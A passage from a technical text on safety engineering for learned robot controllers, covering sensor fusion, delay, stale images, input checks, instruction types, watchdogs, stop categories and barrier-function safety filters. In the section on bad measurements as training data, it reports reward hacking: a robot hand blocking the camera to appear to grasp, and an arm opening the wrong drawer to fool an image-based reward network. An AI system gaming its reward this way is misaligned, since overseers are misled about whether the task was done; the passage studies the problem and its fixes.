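No single reading is exact, so estimation software combines each new measurement with a prediction from the previous estimate. The Kalman filter, the standard method, gives more weight to the less uncertain of the two. Suppose the hand is approaching a fixture on the bench at 1.0 m/s. Its last estimated distance from the fixture was 400 mm, with a standard deviation of 8 mm.

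- **Predict.** In 0.1 s the hand moves 100 mm, so the predicted distance is 300 mm. Uncertainty about the motion adds a standard deviation of 6 mm, and the variance becomes 8² + 6² = 100 mm².
- **Measure.** The depth camera gives 320 mm, with a standard deviation of 20 mm and therefore a variance of 400 mm².
- **Weight.** The gain is $K = 100/(100+400) = 0.2$.
- **Update.** The new estimate is 300 + 0.2 × (320 − 300) = 304 mm. Its variance is (1 − 0.2) × 100 = 80 mm², a standard deviation of about 9 mm.

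The estimate moves only a fifth of the way to the measurement because the camera is the less certain of the two inputs. The estimate is also more accurate than either input, provided that the errors scatter around zero. If the camera always reads 20 mm too long, the estimate is wrong, but the calculated uncertainty is just as small. Engineers can add the offset as a second unknown for the filter to estimate, but then they need a reference, such as touching the fixture at a known position.

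Learned controllers have trouble with offsets too. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) describes a dancing humanoid trained in simulation with only random jitter. On the real robot, the position estimate drifted and the controller followed it, so the robot moved sideways and sometimes fell. The remedy was to train with drifting errors, so that the controller relied less on absolute position.

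### What a tenth of a second costs

The 304 mm estimate is the hand's distance from the fixture when the camera took its image. The controller issues an instruction based on that image 0.1 s later, when the hand is only 204 mm away. Braking takes another 100 mm, so the hand stops 104 mm from the fixture. A controller that treated the image as current would calculate that distance as 204 mm.

One remedy is to predict forward. The joint encoders are much faster than the camera, so software can add up the hand's motion since the image:

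$$\hat d(t) = \hat d(t-\tau) - \int_{t-\tau}^{t} v(s)\,ds$$

where $\tau$ is the delay and $v$ the speed towards the fixture. This handles the arm's own movement well, even if it slowed down in the meantime. What remains is mostly uncertainty in the delay itself, and 20 ms of that is worth 20 mm at full speed.

The other remedy is to widen the margin by treating everything as closer than it appears. This is simpler, but a fixed margin of 0.12 m is ten times what the arm needs when it moves at 0.1 m/s. For the person's motion, however, a wider margin has no good substitute, because nobody can reliably predict which way a hand will go, and a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.16 m in the 0.1 s delay. It therefore makes sense to predict the robot's motion and widen the margin for the person's. The separation formula already adds margin for the person's motion during the scanner's delay.

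Delay also includes the wait for the camera's next image. If fingers enter the camera's view just after it takes an image, they first appear in the next one, up to 0.1 s later at 10 images a second.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a robot moved smoothly with a total delay of 40 ms: about 30 ms from camera to computer, 5 ms for processing and 5 ms for the network. When the researchers increased the network's delay to 60 ms, the arm jittered and performance dropped substantially.

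### Learned controllers with late or frozen images

In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) tested π0.5 on ten simulated tabletop tasks with delays of up to 400 ms and the camera turned by up to 60 degrees. They ran each combination of delay and camera angle from the same 200 starting situations, for a total of 4,000 rollouts. They counted a rollout as a violation if the robot pushed an uninvolved object more than 2 cm or pressed on something with more than 150 N.

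| Camera view | Violation rate, no added delay | Violation rate, 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Turned by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

The delay added 3.5 percentage points in the familiar view and 37 in the unfamiliar one. Liu and Thapa Magar explain part of this difference with a threshold. Delay and a changed view each reduce the safety margin, and nothing goes wrong until the margin is gone. A laboratory that tested the delay and the changed view separately would have missed most of the danger. The experiment used one model in simulation, with artificial delay, so the exact numbers may not apply to a real arm.

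Task success followed the same pattern. The 400 ms delay lowered it from 97% to 92% in the familiar view and from 57% to 6% in the turned view. *Homeward* (2026), which also used altered or drifting camera views, found that success fell by 15 to 48 percentage points when controllers received observations 0.25 s old. Those controllers did not compensate for the delay, and they repeated movements they had already made, whereas Liu and Thapa Magar's robot skipped planned actions whose time had passed.

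Losing a camera image can be less dangerous than getting an old one. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) either blacked out one camera or repeated its last image. When they did this to π0.5's wrist camera from the start of a simulated task, the success rate fell from 95.3% to 21.3% with black images and to zero with frozen ones. The robot disturbed other objects in 5.3% of rollouts with black images and 42.7% with frozen ones. It never exerted sustained high force with black images, but did so in 36% of rollouts with frozen ones.

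In simulation, frozen camera images led to extreme joint positions, probably because commands based on a frozen image start out almost normal and go wrong as the image gets older. Trials on a real arm didn't consistently reproduce those positions. In ten real trials per condition, the task succeeded ten times with clean images, nine with the scene camera black and five with it frozen. It never succeeded when the wrist camera was black or frozen. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, the simulated robot dropped more objects with black images than with frozen ones.

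Which sensor matters most depends on the controller. Cui and colleagues found that noise in the hand position reported to the models made no difference to success, apparently because the models located the arm in the images. When they added 2 cm of noise to the position estimate used by the fast motor loop, one model's success fell from 0.960 to 0.470. *PredVLA* (2026) studies a model with under a million parameters that relied more on joint readings than on images. Corrupting a quarter of its joint readings lowered success by up to 50 percentage points, while corrupting half of its images lowered it by less than five. Engineers therefore have to measure how sensitive their own controller is to errors in each sensor, and measure it again if learning might have changed it.

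### Why the scanner stays separate

The bench's safety-rated scanner checks its own optics and electronics. If it detects a fault, it switches off its output signals and the arm stops. A cut cable also stops the arm. An ordinary camera doesn't guarantee a stop when it fails. If its stream freezes, the software may keep supplying the last image.

A separate scanner also makes it less likely that the controller and the protective stop fail together. Suppose the controller misses a reaching hand once in 1,000 times and the scanner once in 100,000. If these misses are independent, both happen together once in 100 million reaches. Now suppose the controller and the protective stop share one camera, and glare blinds it once in 10,000 reaches. Both then fail together at least that often, which is 10,000 times as often as with separate sensors, however good the camera's software is. Sharing a sensor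 also removes the second measurement that could expose the fault. Separate sensors aren't perfectly independent, though, since a sheet of packaging could block both.

Adding a sensor to the learned system helps, but it doesn't provide this separation. Li gave a simulated humanoid a learned collision filter, a type of safety filter discussed later. The collision rate was 0.49 without the filter, 0.30 when the filter used a camera, 0.20 with lidar and 0.18 with both. But one network reads both sensors, so a fault in it would still disable the protection.

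Humanoid makers use different kinds of sensors. Generative Bionics' Gene.01 combines a skin that senses force and proximity with independent safety-critical control, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). Agility Robotics' Digit 5 detects people with vision-based sensors and an onboard chip, then moves aside, stops or sits down, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). An assessor of any vision-based design would want to know whether the sensors that detect people also guide the robot's work.

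### Checking the inputs

Even with a separate scanner, software should check the controller's inputs. Every check sometimes stops the arm unnecessarily, and people tend to switch off a check that does this too often.

The check for stale data compares each timestamp with the current time. It should also compare successive images, because sensor noise means that two real images are almost never identical, so an exact repeat is probably old data. At 10 images a second, an eight-hour shift produces 288,000 images. If one in 10,000 arrives late and each late image stops the arm, the arm stops about 29 times per shift. Waiting for two late images in a row would prevent most of those stops, but would let the hand travel another 0.1 m on old data.

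Range checks reject impossible values, such as a joint angle beyond the mechanical stop or a jump of 0.1 rad in a millisecond. They take little computation and rarely raise a false alarm if the limits are wide. Tight limits are risky for force, because a real collision produces a sudden spike that the software might discard as a glitch. Range checks can't detect wrong values that are plausible, such as those in a frozen image.

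A disagreement check compares two sensors, or a measurement with a prediction. In the Kalman example, the camera and the prediction differed by 20 mm. The expected standard deviation of that difference is $\sqrt{100+400}$, or about 22 mm, so the reading was unremarkable. A reading of 400 mm would have been 4.5 standard deviations out. With normally distributed errors and 10 readings a second, an alarm set at three standard deviations would give about 97 false alarms an hour. An alarm set at five would almost never give a false alarm, but it would miss any single error below 11 cm. When two sensors disagree, a third can help show which is wrong. A simulation running beside the robot can provide another comparison.

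Learned controllers don't reliably resolve such conflicts themselves. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) gave six models contradictory camera views in simulation, and their success rates fell from 92.5–98.8% to 52–70%.

The hardest check is for scenes unlike the training data, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls covariate shift. A detector scores how unusual each moment is, and engineers set the threshold that triggers an alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets it at the highest score from 19 successful rollouts. If the next successful rollout happens under the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. At that rate, a bench arm that places a part every 5 s would average 36 false alarms an hour.

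The actual false-alarm rate can be much higher than intended. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the thresholds were meant to flag about 10% of successful rollouts, but on real robots one detector flagged about 60%. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that wear, sensor drift and changed surroundings weaken the guarantee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a detector catches failures.

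Online learning makes this worse because every update can change what a normal rollout looks like. A version that lasts for only five successful episodes, as in Gu and colleagues' system, can't supply 19 successful rollouts for calibration. Given these false alarms, a strange scene should probably slow the bench arm to 0.25 m/s rather than stop it.

### When bad measurements become training data

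Suppose someone knocks the overhead camera, and every part appears 20 mm to the left of its true position. A frozen controller misses the parts until someone realigns the camera. A controller that keeps learning may learn to reach 20 mm further right because that increases its reward, but it will then miss to the right once the camera is realigned. The faulty measurements also stay in the stored data and can influence later updates, so each record should include the calibration in use at the time, and engineers should be able to remove data from a faulty period. *Physical AI* similarly warns against learning that conceals hardware drift.

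*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that a robot learning a model of its own motion can mistake sensor noise for a real change in the machine and update its controller wrongly. The paper's hardware experiments avoided this problem by using accurate external motion tracking. The paper suggests giving uncertain measurements less weight.

Some errors do little harm. *Contact-UAN* retrained a simulated humanoid's motor model on data with a constant tilt error of up to 2°, and controllers trained with that model stayed upright for 20 s in at least 97% of cases. The model was learning how the motors respond, and the tilt error had little bearing on that. A 20 mm offset in the parts' positions, by contrast, would directly affect the task.

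Sensors can also corrupt the reward. In the memory-card and timing-belt experiments described earlier, a network detected success from camera images, and a robot can learn to trigger such a detector without completing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robot hand that was rewarded for grasping an object by people watching through one camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

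In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers, using rewards from a network that scored images. They then tested it on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each type of training. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, but the arm also opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3%. When the reward came from the simulator's exact record of the drawers, the success rate was 20.0% and the wrong-drawer rate was 10.0%.

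The network gave most failures low scores, but opening the wrong drawer looked enough like success to score much higher. Training therefore replaced ordinary failures with both real successes and wrong-drawer openings. The success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer openings. One fix was to rescore each rollout on images in which the other drawers were back in their original positions. Moving those drawers then no longer raised the score, and the wrong-drawer rate on the real arm was 10.8%.

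At the bench, a switch inside the fixture would be better evidence that a part is in place than an image alone. The controller might still learn to press the switch with an empty gripper, so the reward should also require that the gripper has released the part and moved away.

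## Issuing control instructions the robot can safely carry out

Even with accurate measurements, a controller can send the motors an instruction they can't safely carry out. The effect depends on the kind of instruction. According to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the Franka research arm accepts instructions up to 1,000 times a second, which can set the torque, position or speed of its joints, or the position or speed of its hand. Some learned controllers also choose how stiffly the arm moves, and many plan several actions at once.

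### Kinds of instruction

| Instruction | What the motor loop does | What the controller can learn through it | What a wrong value does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torques | Applies them, often after adding torque to cancel gravity | Motion and force together | Accelerates the arm until the value changes or something blocks it |
| Joint position targets | Pulls each joint toward its target like a damped spring | Accurate movement, but force only indirectly | Pulls the arm to the wrong place or presses on whatever is in the way |
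| Hand speeds | Tracks the joint speeds that software calculates from them | Smooth movement and when to slow down | Keeps the hand moving the wrong way |
| Target position and stiffness | Acts as a spring of the chosen stiffness | Where to be firm and where to yield | Presses too hard or misses the target |
| Sequence of future actions | Carries them out one by one | Movements that stay consistent for a second or so | Continues after the scene has changed |

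Torque instructions give the controller the most freedom, but it must also handle the arm's geometry and dynamics, as *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023) explains. Errors also build up quickly. Suppose the bench arm, whose effective mass is 9 kg, receives torques that push the hand 45 N too hard. The excess force adds 5 m/s² of acceleration (45 ÷ 9), so after a single 0.1 s instruction the hand is moving 0.5 m/s faster than intended.

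In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) found torque instructions harder to train and unstable in simulation. They compared four other kinds of instruction for picking up a block, and all four succeeded at least 98% of the time in simulation. In 12 trials of each on a real Franka arm, the arm succeeded every time with joint speeds and with small changes in joint position, five times with small changes in hand position, and never with hand speeds.

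The likely reason is that software has to convert hand movements into joint movements. Small errors in the modelled geometry distort the result, and in some arm positions the conversion requires abrupt joint motion. Small changes in hand position may still be a reasonable choice for the bench controller, since Zang and colleagues' controllers also use them and learn on the physical robot, where the geometry is real.

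Joint speeds gave the smoothest movement, with less than a third of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of joint position steps. The motor loop multiplies every jump in a position target by the stiffness, whereas small fluctuations in speed instructions partly average out. But when pushing the block, the joint-speed controller had a median of eight collisions per trial, compared with none for the joint-position controller. The researchers had lowered the stiffness used with position targets, so the arm yielded on contact.

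No kind of instruction is best for everything, as *Physical AI* also concludes. It cites an experiment in which one imitation-learning method did better with position instructions and two others with speed instructions.

### How stiffness sets the force of contact

The spring-and-damping law that turns a joint's position target into torque has the same form for the hand as a whole, with force in place of torque:

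$$F = k\,(x_{\text{target}} - x) - c\,v$$

Here $k$ is the stiffness, $c$ the damping and $v$ the speed. Suppose a person's hand is lying on the bench, and an instruction puts the gripper's target 50 mm below the point where the gripper touches the hand. Once the gripper has stopped, $v$ is zero and only the first term is left.

| Stiffness | Lasting force on the person's hand | Within the 140 N limit? |
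|---|---|---|
| 500 N/m | 25 N | Yes |
| 2,000 N/m | 100 N | Yes |
| 5,000 N/m | 250 N | No |

For a 50 mm error, the highest acceptable stiffness is 2,800 N/m (140 N ÷ 0.05 m). However, low stiffness does little to soften the initial impact, and it makes the hand less accurate. If friction resists the hand with 10 N, the hand stops 2 mm short of its target at 5,000 N/m and 20 mm short at 500 N/m.

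A controller that sends only small position changes can still produce a dangerous force if the software adds each change to the previous target instead of the measured position. Suppose the robot's hand is blocked while the controller sends five instructions, each to move 25 mm further in the same direction. If the software adds each change to the measured position, the target is never more than 25 mm from the hand, and with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m the force stays at 50 N. If it adds each change to the previous target, the target ends up 125 mm away and the force reaches 250 N.

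*Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space* (2019) was an early proposal to let the controller choose the arm's stiffness. *CompVLA* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) added this to π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The model keeps the stiffness at 500 N/m in most directions and lowers it to 200 N/m in the direction of contact. To press on a surface, it places the target position behind the surface, at a distance equal to the desired force divided by the stiffness. For example, pressing with 15 N at 200 N/m requires a target 75 mm behind the surface.

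Over three tasks that involved pressing or pushing, this controller succeeded 67.1% of the time, compared with 31.5% for π0 and 54.4% for the best alternative, which had a force sensor. Controllers that sent only positions often lost contact or pressed so hard that they triggered the arm's safety stop. On a task with a small button, however, the new controller did worse than π0 (35% against 45%), mainly because it often failed to reach the button. The method also introduces a failure of its own, in which the hand moves up to 75 mm too far because the surface that would hold it back isn't there.

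Damping has to suit both the stiffness $k$ and the mass $m$. A value of $2\sqrt{km}$ stops a spring from overshooting. Kim and colleagues use $2\sqrt{k}$, which assumes a mass of 1 kg. At 500 N/m their formula gives 45 N·s/m, but a 9 kg arm needs 134 N·s/m. With the lower value and no other friction, the bench hand would overshoot a sudden change of target by about a third of the change.

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate vision-language model to set both stiffness and damping from images and the task description. The paper reports fewer excessive forces than with position-only controllers.

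### How far the hand moves between instructions

The speeds of the slow and fast loops vary between robots. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a learned arm controller 100 times a second and the fast loop beneath it 1,000 times a second. On a humanoid, they used 40 and 400 times a second. The fast loop can correct for friction or a small push within milliseconds, but it uses only joint measurements, so it tracks an outdated target as closely as a current one.

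At the bench, each instruction lasts 0.1 s, during which the hand may travel 0.1 m. If the next instruction is late, a hand given a target position stops when it gets there, but a hand given a speed keeps moving.

Large models are often too slow to produce each action separately, so they predict a sequence of actions, often called an action chunk. If the bench arm runs half a second of actions without new sensing, its hand may travel 0.5 m. If a person's fingers appear just after the last image, the controller can't detect them until it takes the next image at the end of the sequence. The hand could then move another 0.1 m while the controller computes and 0.1 m while the arm brakes, for a total of 0.7 m. The safety-rated scanner must therefore be able to interrupt a sequence at any point.

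### How recent controllers handle the delay

The simplest method is to run part of a sequence of instructions, stop, and wait for the next sequence. This makes the robot slow, and it can't react while it waits. Computing the next sequence while the current one runs avoids the pause, but the two may not fit together. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm whose current sequence goes over an obstacle while the next goes under it. Switching suddenly between them requires a violent acceleration, and averaging them may send the arm into the obstacle.

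Real-time chunking fixes the actions that will run during the computation and generates the rest to continue from them. With π0.5 on a two-armed robot, an extra 200 ms of delay didn't slow the work. With 100 ms of extra delay, averaging overlapping predictions made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the protective stop. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) also feeds the committed actions into the next prediction, which takes 80 ms. *VLASH* (2025) calculates where the robot will be when the new actions start and predicts from there.

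The delay depends on where the model runs. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimates for π0 of 53 ms on a robot's own computer and 273 ms on a remote server over a slow connection. At full speed, the bench hand travels 27 cm in 273 ms.

Agouzoul also tested several methods on simulated tabletop tasks, using a smaller model. With a delay of 20 control steps, plain switching fell from about 61% success to between 10% and 12%, and real-time chunking fell from about 75% to 20%. The best method at that delay succeeded about 58% of the time. It added a small network that corrects every action using the latest image. VLASH came close, but in this test it was given the robot's true future state, which a real robot wouldn't have.

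*World Action Models in Real Time* (Motubrain Team, 2026) reports tests on a real robot that, like the bench arm, received 10 instructions a second, but with a delay of 0.8 s. When the robot picked objects from a moving conveyor, waiting for each sequence and switching suddenly both scored 20 out of 100, simple averaging scored 40, and a model trained to continue from committed actions scored 96. When it fitted a block into a slot, where nothing moved on its own, waiting did as well as the trained model, scoring 72.5 against 70. Each score is an average of only five trials.

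Methods that join action sequences smoothly can slow a robot's reaction to a person because they rely on the earlier plan still being good. The Motubrain Team acknowledge that this is harmful when an obstacle suddenly appears. At the bench, the hand could move 0.8 m during 0.8 s of committed actions.

A newer approach, described in *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (Dey, Van Gool and Paudel, 2026), has a large model interpret the scene about twice a second while a smaller network predicts actions from current images and the large model's latest output. In simulated tests where the target's motion always changed unexpectedly, this controller grasped the target 44.7% of the time, against 12.7% for a π0-style controller. In the paper's main simulated benchmark, however, the arm carries out eight actions from each prediction at 15 actions a second. This takes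 0.53 s, so at the bench the hand could still move half a metre between predictions.

### Limits on range and rate of change

Fixed guards between the controller and the motors can catch some bad instructions without any learning. The simplest guard rejects or trims values outside a set range. Azimi and colleagues reduced their picking controller's joint speeds to a fifth of the simulated values before using it on the real arm.

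The limit has to apply to the quantity that affects safety. If the bench guard allowed 1.0 m/s separately along each of three axes, the hand could move diagonally at 1.73 m/s, which would require a separation distance of about 1.31 m instead of 0.80 m. The guard should calculate the total speed and, if it is too high, scale down all three components equally to keep the direction. Similarly, if the controller chooses both target and stiffness, the guard has to limit their combined effect, because values that are acceptable individually can together produce too much force.

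A second guard limits how fast an instruction may change. Suppose the bench hand is at rest and the controller asks for 1.0 m/s in the next instruction:

$$\frac{1.0 - 0}{0.1} = 10\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The arm can speed up or brake at no more than 5 m/s². If it is at rest and the controller commands 1.0 m/s, the guard passes only 0 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 m/s for the first 0.1 s step. If the controller commands 1.0 m/s again at the next step, the guard can pass it in full. Software still has to spread each 0.5 m/s change over the 100 cycles the fast loop runs in that time, in steps of 0.005 m/s, because making the whole change in one cycle would require an acceleration of 500 m/s². According to Franka Robotics, Franka arms stop with an error if commanded values differ too much between cycles.

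Trimming can leave the hand short of its target. Suppose the controller plans five instructions at 1.0 m/s to carry the hand 0.5 m to a part. With the gradual start, the hand covers only 0.4 m, and if the sequence continues unchanged, the gripper closes 10 cm short of the part. The controller should therefore receive the executed instruction and plan again. Frequent trimming may also mean that something is wrong with the controller, so the arm should slow or stop after a long run of trimmed instructions.

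These guards check one value at a time, which isn't enough to keep a moving arm within its workspace. At 1.0 m/s the bench hand needs 10 cm to brake, so if it is moving toward an edge 5 cm away, it will cross that edge whatever the next instruction is.

Muraccioli and colleagues saw the same weakness when they simulated a humanoid walking fast. Exceeding joint limits ended 84% of the runs, and collisions between the robot's own parts ended the other 16%. Capping the torque made no difference. Preventing such violations requires a filter that accounts for future states, as the next section explains.

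### When instructions stop arriving

A watchdog is a timer that stops the robot if no new command arrives in time. On Franka arms, each command must arrive within 1 ms. According to Franka Robotics, the arm continues with the same acceleration if a command is missed, and stops after 20 consecutive missed commands. At the bench arm's limit of 5 m/s², 20 ms of continued acceleration would add 0.1 m/s to the hand's speed.

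The slow loop needs its own watchdog. Software that turns 10 instructions a second into 1,000 motor commands can keep sending commands after the learned controller has crashed, so the fast watchdog does not detect the crash. A stored sequence can hide a crash in the same way. The slow watchdog should check a counter that only the learned controller can advance. If it waits 0.15 s after the last instruction before triggering the brakes, the hand can travel 0.15 m in that time and another 0.10 m while braking.

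The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop. Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes how they work on the company's arms:

- **Category 0** removes power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path.
- **Category 1** brakes the arm along its path under power, then removes the power.
- **Category 2** also brakes under power but leaves it on afterwards.

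Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop, which removes power, when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the system detects a fault, since the motors may no longer be reliable. But a machine can keep moving after it loses power, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until it coasts to rest.

For the bench scanner, a category 1 stop fits the calculation behind the 0.80 m limit, which assumes controlled braking at 5 m/s². Engineers would have to measure the stopping distance for a category 0 stop separately. The robot could use a category 2 stop when it briefly loses instructions, so the arm can resume without a restart.

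### Why a balancing robot needs power to stop

An unpowered humanoid falls over even when brakes lock every joint, because it behaves like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor and starts 2 cm horizontally from the point of support, that offset grows to about 20 cm in 0.9 s. To stay up, the robot has to keep adjusting its joints. On Figure's humanoid, a dedicated layer handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second, according to *Introducing Helix 02*.

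A fallback that is safe for an arm may not be safe for a humanoid. Muraccioli and colleagues tested one mode in which each motor only resists movement, with a torque proportional to its speed. This slows the joints but can't hold the body up. A safer sequence is to finish the step, regain balance, sit or kneel, and only then remove power. That takes time and working motors, so people have to stay far enough away that the robot can't fall on them if it fails to complete the sequence.

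### What the command log should hold

For every instruction, the log should record what the controller proposed, what the robot executed, and the reason for any difference. At the bench, half a second could look like this:

| Time | Proposed speed | Executed speed | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 1.0 m/s | 0.5 m/s | Acceleration limit |
| 0.10 s | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | None |
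| 0.20 s | 1.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s | Speed limit |
| 0.30 s | None received | 1.0 m/s | Last instruction repeated |
| 0.35 s | None received | Braking to 0 | Watchdog: 0.15 s without an instruction |

A log of executed speeds alone would show no problem with this controller until it stopped sending instructions. Each entry also needs the controller version and the time of the image on which the instruction was based. It should include the motion that the sensors then measured as well, because the arm may not move as the executed instruction specified. At 200 bytes each, the entries from an eight-hour shift take up less than 60 MB.

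Engineers could also track how far the torque each controller version requests differs from the torque the safety filter allows. On a real humanoid, Muraccioli and colleagues found that this difference averaged 2.6 N·m with one version of their filter and 12.4 N·m with another, with short spikes as the feet hit the ground. If the difference rises after a controller update, the new version is relying more on the filter.

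Online learning needs both the proposed and the executed speed. If the training data contain only the proposed 1.0 m/s, the learner attributes the result to a speed the arm never reached. The proposed speed is still necessary because some learning algorithms use it to calculate an update. Comparing it with the executed 0.5 m/s also shows whether the controller keeps proposing speeds the arm cannot reach.

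## Checking each instruction with a safety filter

Unlike limits on range and rate of change, a safety filter also accounts for what can happen after an instruction.

At the bench, the safety-rated scanner still protects the person. The filter only keeps the arm away from stationary objects. For example, the robot's hand might have to stay at least 0.2 m from a fixture while the fixture's clamps are closing.

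### The safe set

The safe set contains only the states from which the robot can still keep within its limits for ever. It leaves out a hand that is 0.25 m from the fixture and approaching at 1.0 m/s, because that hand can no longer stop in time. If $d$ is the distance to the fixture and $v$ the speed towards it, the safe set is every state with

$$d - 0.2 \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{10}$$

The left side is the room that remains, and the right side is the distance the arm needs to brake at 5 m/s².

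From any state in the safe set, at least one instruction keeps the robot in the set. The filter allows only such instructions, so a robot that starts in the set stays in it after every instruction.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter by two conditions. The filter's output must keep the robot inside the largest possible safe set, whatever the controller proposes. If the proposal would already do that, the filter must leave it unchanged. A filter that always braked would keep the bench arm safe but would fail the second condition.

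### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, usually written $h$, is a number that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the fixture, $h = d - 0.2$. The filter lets $h$ shrink only in proportion to what is left of it:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the hand may use up its margin. When the hand moves towards the fixture at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the rate $v$, so with $\alpha = 2$ per second the rule becomes $v \le 2h$. The speed limit falls as the hand gets closer and reaches zero at the edge.

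Many instructions may satisfy the rule, and the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal. This is a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_u \; \lVert u - u_{\text{proposed}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot u \ge -\alpha h$$

The instruction $u$ is the hand's velocity, and $\nabla h$ is the direction in which $h$ grows fastest, here straight away from the fixture. With a single constraint like this one, a short formula gives the answer, as Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) show in *CBF-RL*, so the software doesn't need a numerical solver. At the bench, the calculation goes like this:

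1. The hand is 0.5 m from the fixture, so $h$ = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 m.
2. The highest allowed speed towards the fixture is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s.
3. The controller asks for 1.0 m/s, straight at the fixture.
4. The closest allowed speed is 0.6 m/s, so the filter sends that.

If the controller had commanded 0.8 m/s towards the fixture and 0.6 m/s sideways, the filter would have reduced the speed towards the fixture to 0.6 m/s and left the sideways speed unchanged.

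If the filter allows for the 0.1 m that the hand may have moved since the camera image, $h$ is 0.2 m and the filter permits a hand speed of 0.4 m/s. The hand then comes to rest about 0.3 m from the fixture instead of 0.2 m, because the filter uses this simple allowance instead of predicting the hand's motion forward.

The rule works only if the arm can slow down as fast as the speed limit falls. When the hand moves at the limit, its speed is $v = 2h$. Since $h$ shrinks at the rate $v$, the speed has to fall at the rate $2v$. At 1.0 m/s that means braking at 2 m/s², which is well within the arm's maximum of 5 m/s².

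The hand must brake harder if the filter starts up when the hand is already moving at 1.0 m/s. Slowing to 0.6 m/s within one 0.1 s instruction takes 4 m/s², which is within the arm's limit. Slowing to 0.4 m/s would take 6 m/s², more than the arm can manage, so the hand would be too fast for slightly longer than one instruction. It would still stop in time, because a full stop takes 0.1 m and at least 0.2 m remains. In normal use the filter begins slowing the hand at 0.7 m (0.8 m with the allowance for delay), so the hand shouldn't have to brake this sharply.

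Each instruction also lasts 0.1 s, during which the margin keeps shrinking. With $\alpha = 2$, the hand uses up a fifth of its margin per instruction, and its allowed speeds for successive instructions, starting at 0.5 m, are 0.60, 0.48, 0.38 and 0.31 m/s. With $\alpha$ above 10, a single instruction could carry it over the edge. For curved boundaries, Yang and colleagues prove that holding an instruction adds an error that becomes negligible when the steps are short enough, typically 0.01 s or less. The filter therefore works better in or near the fast motor loop than at the controller's rate of 10 instructions a second.

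### A barrier filter on an arm and a humanoid

A motor can't change a joint's speed instantly, because torque produces acceleration. The filter that Muraccioli and colleagues built therefore chooses accelerations. For a distance or joint-angle limit, its rule is

$$\ddot h + \lambda \dot h + \frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}\, h \ge 0$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit and $\zeta$, which is at least 1, makes the approach more gradual. With $\lambda = 8$ per second and $\zeta = 1$, a bench hand moving at 1.0 m/s with 0.3 m of margin would have to brake at 8 × 1.0 − 16 × 0.3 = 3.2 m/s². One optimisation problem handles all the limits on joint angles, joint speeds, torques and the distances between the robot's own parts.

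The team tested the filter on a seven-joint Kinova arm, using a publicly available controller that hadn't been trained to respect limits. As the arm moved back and forth between two points 200 mm apart, the filter changed its path by less than 0.5 mm beyond the controller's own variation. The team then started the arm from a posture the controller hadn't trained with. A joint went past its limit and the hardware shut down when the filter was off, but the filter kept that joint within its limit when it was on.

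The harder test used a Unitree H1 humanoid, whose walking controller had already been trained with penalties for breaking limits. On the real robot, the controller still broke them about 10 times a second, counting all joints.

| Limit | Violations per second, no filter | Filter that stays close to the proposed torques | Filter that stays close to the resulting accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
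| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Joint angle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

Most of the improvement was in torque violations. Joint-speed violations fell only a little with one version of the filter and rose with the other. Each run lasted about a minute, so the difference between the versions may not mean much. In simulation, both versions removed every violation, which suggests that the remaining violations on the real machine came from differences between it and the filter's model.

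### Reachability analysis

It is hard to write a barrier function by hand for a complicated robot. Reachability analysis calculates the safe set instead. For each state $s$, it finds the smallest margin the robot would ever have if it avoided the hazard as well as possible from then on. This margin is the state's value $V(s)$, and the safe set is every state whose value is at least zero.

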